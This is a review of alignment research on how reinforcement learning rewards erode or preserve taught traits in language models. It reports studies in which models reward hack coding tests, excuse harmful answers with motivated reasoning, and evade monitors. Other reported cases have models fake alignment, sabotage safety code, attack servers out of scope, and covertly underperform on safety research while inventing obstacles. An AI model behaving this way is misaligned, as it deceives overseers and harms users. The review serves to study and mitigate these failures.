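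The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. To check whether the conversations alone could explain this, the researchers reused them but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead. None of the ten representative tests improved significantly, which suggests that the reward caused the improvement.

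In a separate run, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on tests unrelated to health, including one in which it could cheat on impossible coding tasks, where its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This would be expected if rewarding good conduct through RL had strengthened a general disposition and not just medical habits.

Part of the change was greater caution. On the alignment tests, the model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the control. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused, so caution doesn't explain the whole change.

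They then tested how well the improvement held up under pressure, first with a prompt that told each model to act as a bad medical adviser. The control model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on the traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to instructions.

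In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Fall in the model before RL | Fall after RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

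Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one trained with RL. However, this comparison was with the model before any RL, not with the control that had received the same amount of ordinary RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of RL might make existing behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the ordinary RL model on the same bad advice would test whether that explains the difference.

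## When the reward opposes a taught disposition

Suppose a developer teaches a model never to cheat on a test, then trains it by RL to write programs. One task asks for a function that counts the primes below a given number, and the grading program checks only that the function returns 15 when given 50. If the model writes a function that always returns 15, it breaks the rule it learned but earns the full reward.

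The developer used the test as a proxy for a working program and did not mean to reward cheating. The standard term for behaviour that scores highly without solving the task as intended is reward hacking, which is how *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses it. A reward that reinforces behaviour the model was earlier trained to avoid is an opposing reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

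The formula for the push on a trait implies that reward favours cheating most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do. A cheat that always passes has an advantage of 0.95 if the model honestly solves the task 5% of the time, but only 0.05 if it does so 95% of the time. Developers favour hard tasks because GRPO gets no training signal from tasks the model always solves.

A response that reports the test as faulty scores the same as any other failure, and so does an honest "I don't know" on a maths problem.

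### A model with a constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a taught character persists under training with such a reward. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The America and cheese rules served as markers because the original model has neither preference.

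The researchers first trained the model on 25 million tokens of invented documents about an AI that follows the constitution. They then fine-tuned it on about 5,100 questions and answers, 2,052 of them about situations where a rule applied. The original model had written these demonstrations with the constitution in its prompt, along with an instruction to analyse each request using the relevant rules and refer to them explicitly. The researchers removed the constitution and the instruction before fine-tuning, so the model learned to consult rules that were no longer in its prompt. Finally, they trained it with 60 steps of GRPO, which rewarded answers that a judge model found helpful and consistent with the constitution without seeing the reasoning traces.

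The character-trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks with exploitable grading rules, such as a thank-you note that scores higher the more it uses words like "grateful". But in fictional office scenarios, two of the three versions took harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, more often than the original model.

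The three versions contained the same rules but differed in how the rules were justified. In one, the rules had no justification. In another, they bound the model because its constitution assigns them. In the third, four of the rules were derived from the fifth, loyalty to America.

### Paying for harmful answers

In the first experiment with an opposing reward, the researchers gave the model harmful requests both in their original wording and reworded in a particular style. They rewarded it for answering the reworded requests and penalized it for answering the originals. They then tested it on 313 other harmful requests reworded in the same style.

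| Earlier training | Reward on the other prompts | Harmful answers before (%) | After 60 steps (%) | After 120 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly helpfulness | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Character training | Mostly helpfulness | at most 1.4 | 60 | 85–91 |
| Character training | Following the constitution | at most 1.4 | 16–32 | 57–73 |

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Rewarding models for following the constitution on every prompt except the reworded harmful requests slowed it further. Yet by step 120, these models gave harmful answers to about 65% of the requests, and the rate was still rising.

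The slowing didn't depend on the rule against harm. When the researchers repeated the character training without that rule, the model reached 59% after 60 steps, about the same as the models that had learned the rule. It had also started with under 1% harmful answers. This low starting point may explain the slowing. If 8% of a model's responses to a request are harmful, 74% of groups of 16 contain at least one for RL to reinforce, compared with only 20% of groups if 1.4% of responses are harmful.

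A low starting rate doesn't give lasting protection, though. In a further run, the researchers used a different cue, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to such requests, but after 150 steps it answered 96% of them. The reward scored how fully the response delivered what the user asked for, so a partly useful response could score higher than a refusal. This may have let training build up the behaviour gradually.

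### Rules as material for excuses

After 120 steps of RL, the character-trained models still referred to their rules in their reasoning. A judge model examined the reasoning before each harmful answer. In 92% of the character-trained models' cases, the reasoning argued that the rules did not apply. The figure was 34% for the original model after the same RL, and that model often treated the request as an ordinary problem.

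The arguments were usually poor. In one trace, the model dismissed a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". When asked about using stolen credit cards, one model reasoned that the crime was non-lethal and another that it was not violent, although their rules also covered crimes that injure others. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach.

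About 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers came after text that described the request as harmful or questioned whether to answer it, compared with 24% of the original model's. The demonstrations had trained the models to consult the rules before answering. They still did this after RL, but then produced excuses for answering instead of refusals.

Selection could produce this result without any reward for excuses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses consult the rules, 100 don't, and 5% of each group answer the harmful request. Then 45 responses consult the rules, find a reason they don't apply, and answer, while 5 answer without consulting them. If RL makes these 50 successful responses more common in their original proportions, nine out of ten responses will still consult the rules, but nearly all of those will find a reason the rules don't apply.

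If consulting the rules still made refusal more likely, RL would also push the model to stop consulting them. To test how much influence the rules still had after 60 steps, the researchers began some traces with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution and others with a neutral sentence restating the problem. Thinking about the rules could still change a decision, but usually didn't. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 comparisons, and in 524 of these the model refused after the sentence about the constitution and answered after the neutral one.

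Putting the full constitution back in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs, but most of the effect of the opposing reward remained. A developer therefore can't count on such a prompt to undo this kind of training.

These excuses are at least visible, so a monitor could look for a model that repeatedly makes them. The result is also a reason not to judge a model's disposition by how often it mentions its principles. Counting references to the constitution would have made these models look more principled than the original, even in responses that broke the rules.

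The reasons given for the rules made little difference. All three versions, including the one that derived its rules from a deeper value, became about equally harmful and used similar excuses. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that ethical reasons improve what a model learns from demonstrations, but their study did not use a reward that opposed the lesson. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

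### Cheating on code

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models on multi-turn coding tasks with tools, where cheating could pass the tests. They did not explicitly reward cheating, so the setup is closer to ordinary training, where developers might reward it by accident.

The measure of cheating was ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a program that follows the specification can't pass them. The prompt also told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, so a model that passed had ignored both the rule it was taught and a direct instruction.

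On one part of this benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The model whose rules were simply assigned reached 52%, and the one whose rules came from loyalty to America reached 13%. The researchers don't treat the large apparent benefit of the deeper value as real, because results varied so much between repeated runs.

Rewarding adherence to the constitution at the same time didn't reduce cheating on these tasks, even though constitution questions made up about a quarter of the text in each training step and some were about not gaming a metric. It did reduce cheating on School of Reward Hacks, where the two models cheated on 26% and 24% of tasks, compared with 37% for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead.

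The lesson carried over from conversation to other single-turn tasks, but not to programming with tools. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues from personal experience with newer models that the part of an AI that talks to users doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. The experiment fits that description, but it would also fit if a trait simply transfers less well to tasks that look very different from its training. This second explanation is simpler because it doesn't require two separate parts.

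Character training may also have made the remaining cheating harder to catch. The researchers gave the transcripts to three monitoring models and set each to flag 2% of honest solutions. On ImpossibleBench's bug-fixing tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. But on the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors did about equally well across models. The character-trained models were probably harder to catch because they cheated on different tasks, where the monitors had more trouble recognizing cheating, and not because they hid the same cheats more skilfully.

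### What outlasted the opposing reward

The character-trained models kept some of what they had learned in areas that the reward didn't cover. After the coding RL, they still cheated on School of Reward Hacks about half as often as the original model. After the harmful-request RL, the original model lied more often than before when pressured to state something false, but the character-trained models' rate of lying barely rose.

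The cheese preference also mostly survived, while the preference for America often faded. The pattern was the same without an opposing reward. When the researchers replaced the reworded harmful requests with harmless ones, the models still picked the listed cheese 90–100% of the time, but their preference for American companies ended between 19% and 89%.

Khursheed and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the two explanations here are guesses. The cheese rule is a list of twelve names, which a model can memorize, while favouring America requires it to recognize which option is American and take a side. The political preference may also conflict with a habit of neutrality from the model's original training, and later RL could bring that habit back. Either way, keeping the cheese preference is poor evidence that a model has kept the rest of its character.

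The rewarded behaviour also spread a little to the office scenarios. Harmful actions there became more common after the harmful-request RL, and their final rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher than after the harmless version. All these results come from one small model.

### Motivated reasoning elsewhere

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, put the rules in the prompt instead of training them into the model. They used RL to train models towards a behaviour, then gave them a constitution that opposed it. As RL went on, the models followed the constitution less and produced more motivated reasoning. Asking them to follow the constitution rigorously increased compliance on average, but in most settings compliance still declined as RL went on.

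Motivated reasoning therefore doesn't require a taught habit of citing rules. A model may produce it whenever a rule it can read or remember conflicts with something training has made it likely to do. Khursheed and colleagues also describe work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on malicious answers without any reasoning. When they switched reasoning on, the models rationalized their misbehaviour. The models can't have copied these excuses from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the inclination to act can come before the argument for it.

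According to Khursheed and colleagues, Colognese and Ward (2026) used SFT to give models a character that favoured cheating, opposed it or was neutral, then trained them with RL on tasks that rewarded cheating. The title of their post summarises the result: *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*. Models that had learned to oppose cheating but cheated anyway showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their cheating unmentioned in their reasoning.

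A model taught a rule can therefore produce some traces with a visible excuse and others with none. The excuses were easy to find in the harmful-request experiment, but a monitor that checks only for excuses would miss the cases Colognese and Ward found, where the traces contained none.

Similar arguments have appeared outside experiments. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In another incident, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing rewards may have contributed, but these cases don't show what caused the behaviour.

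### From cheating to wider misalignment

An opposing reward can also lead a model to break rules it isn't directly rewarded for breaking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned, and try to sabotage code for safety research.

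Later safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent. This resembles the split between conversation and coding in the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, although here the safety training came after the opposing reward.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting. It likely works because only cheating against the developer's wishes fits the character of an untrustworthy AI. Teaching the same idea through documents seems to work less well. Khursheed and colleagues cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

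It is uncertain how often cheating spreads in this way. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's work outside production training, and the "Some" in its title suggests a more limited effect. Khursheed and colleagues found extreme misalignment in at most 0.5% of answers to open-ended questions after any of their training runs. Their models and training environments differed from Anthropic's, so the two results are compatible, and cheating evidently can lead to broad misalignment but doesn't always do so.

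### Learning to please the grader

A model might respond to many conflicting rewards by learning a more general motive to do whatever the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A model that considers hardcoding, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task properly is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves well in that case, but its reason for doing so would disappear if it expected the grader to approve of cheating.

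Good behaviour alone therefore can't rule out reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tests for it by changing what a model believes. Suppose the training documents state that the model's grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and the model starts writing loops that way. The change could come from reward-seeking, or from an assumption that users share the grader's preference. So the documents also state that someone else, such as the user, prefers the opposite, which means the model has to follow one preference or the other.

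Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separate models, because the versions differed mainly in how much RL they had received.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the change. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too different from o3's, or its earlier training may have prevented the change. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single failed replication on another model.

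Khursheed and colleagues' run with the supposed grader shows how such a motive can appear in a trace. By the end, in the reasoning before 94% of its harmful answers, the model cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. But the training had rewarded compliance only when a user claimed to be a grader, so it taught that association directly. In o3, by contrast, the preference for the grader grew during RL without anyone intending to teach it.

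### Underperformance without a known cause

A model can also fall short of a taught standard in the opposite direction, by quietly refusing work that it should either do or openly decline. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it was capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

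The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI writes that openly refusing would arguably have been right. The model may therefore have kept its scruples but failed to be open about them.

The gap grew during RL, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A reward for completed work should favour finishing a task over abandoning it, so an opposing reward is not an obvious explanation. The behaviour could have been a side effect of training on other tasks, and could have grown unnoticed because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

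It also doesn't show that Astra had become worse behaved in general. In September, OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That comparison is hard to interpret because Astra often detects tests. Apollo Research concluded that this made its own tests of Astra much less informative, according to the AI news site Transformer.

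### Are better rewards the remedy?

Many researchers would reply that the experiments with opposing rewards mainly show what bad rewards do. Khursheed and colleagues describe their harmful-request training as very contrived. Half of the training prompts used the special style, and the breach was directly rewarded. Every environment in their coding RL allowed cheating. It would be surprising if the effects of any earlier training lasted long when ignoring it was rewarded so heavily. On this view, developers should fix the reward instead of expecting a character to resist it.

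The controls support this reply, since they show that RL by itself did not cause most of the damage. When the researchers replaced the reworded harmful requests with harmless prompts, the models' rate of harmful answers rose only to about the original model's starting level. When they trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks and restored the tests before grading, the two character-trained models cheated at rates of 0.5% and 6.4% on the benchmark where they had reached 52% and 13%.

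Accurate detection also works well. *Steering RL Training* compares several remedies in a coding task where the model can overwrite its own tests. With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalizing the cheats or leaving them out of the update prevented reward hacking. The resulting models performed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible.

Reinforcement can also reward good conduct directly, as in the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, the same model that learned to excuse harmful answers, but found much weaker benefits in other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

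Real monitors make mistakes. If a monitor catches only obvious cheating, penalizing what it catches makes subtle cheating comparatively more successful. Suppose 10% of responses cheat obviously, 2% cheat subtly, and both kinds always pass the tests. Penalizing only the obvious cheating removes its advantage, so RL can replace it with subtle cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn that a monitor that is useful early in training can later stop detecting cheating.

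GRAFT, a proposed alternative to penalizing detected cheats, confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also removed cheats that the monitors had missed, presumably because those cheats relied on the same parameters.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) tries to keep the model from changing how it represents the task. It applies a KL penalty only to the probabilities the model gives to the words of the prompt, so the model remains free to change its responses. In three tasks, this kept the rate of reward hacking below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

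A developer could also reward a model for correctly reporting that a test is faulty, much as Shi and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable maths problems. The report would then score higher than a failure, though the developer would need a reliable way to check that it was correct.

Even a sound reward wouldn't guarantee that every trait survives. After the bug-fixing RL with protected tests, the model with assigned rules cheated on 30% of the tasks in School of Reward Hacks, up from 23%, and both character-trained models lied more often under pressure. Their preference for America also faded, although nothing in the reward opposed it.
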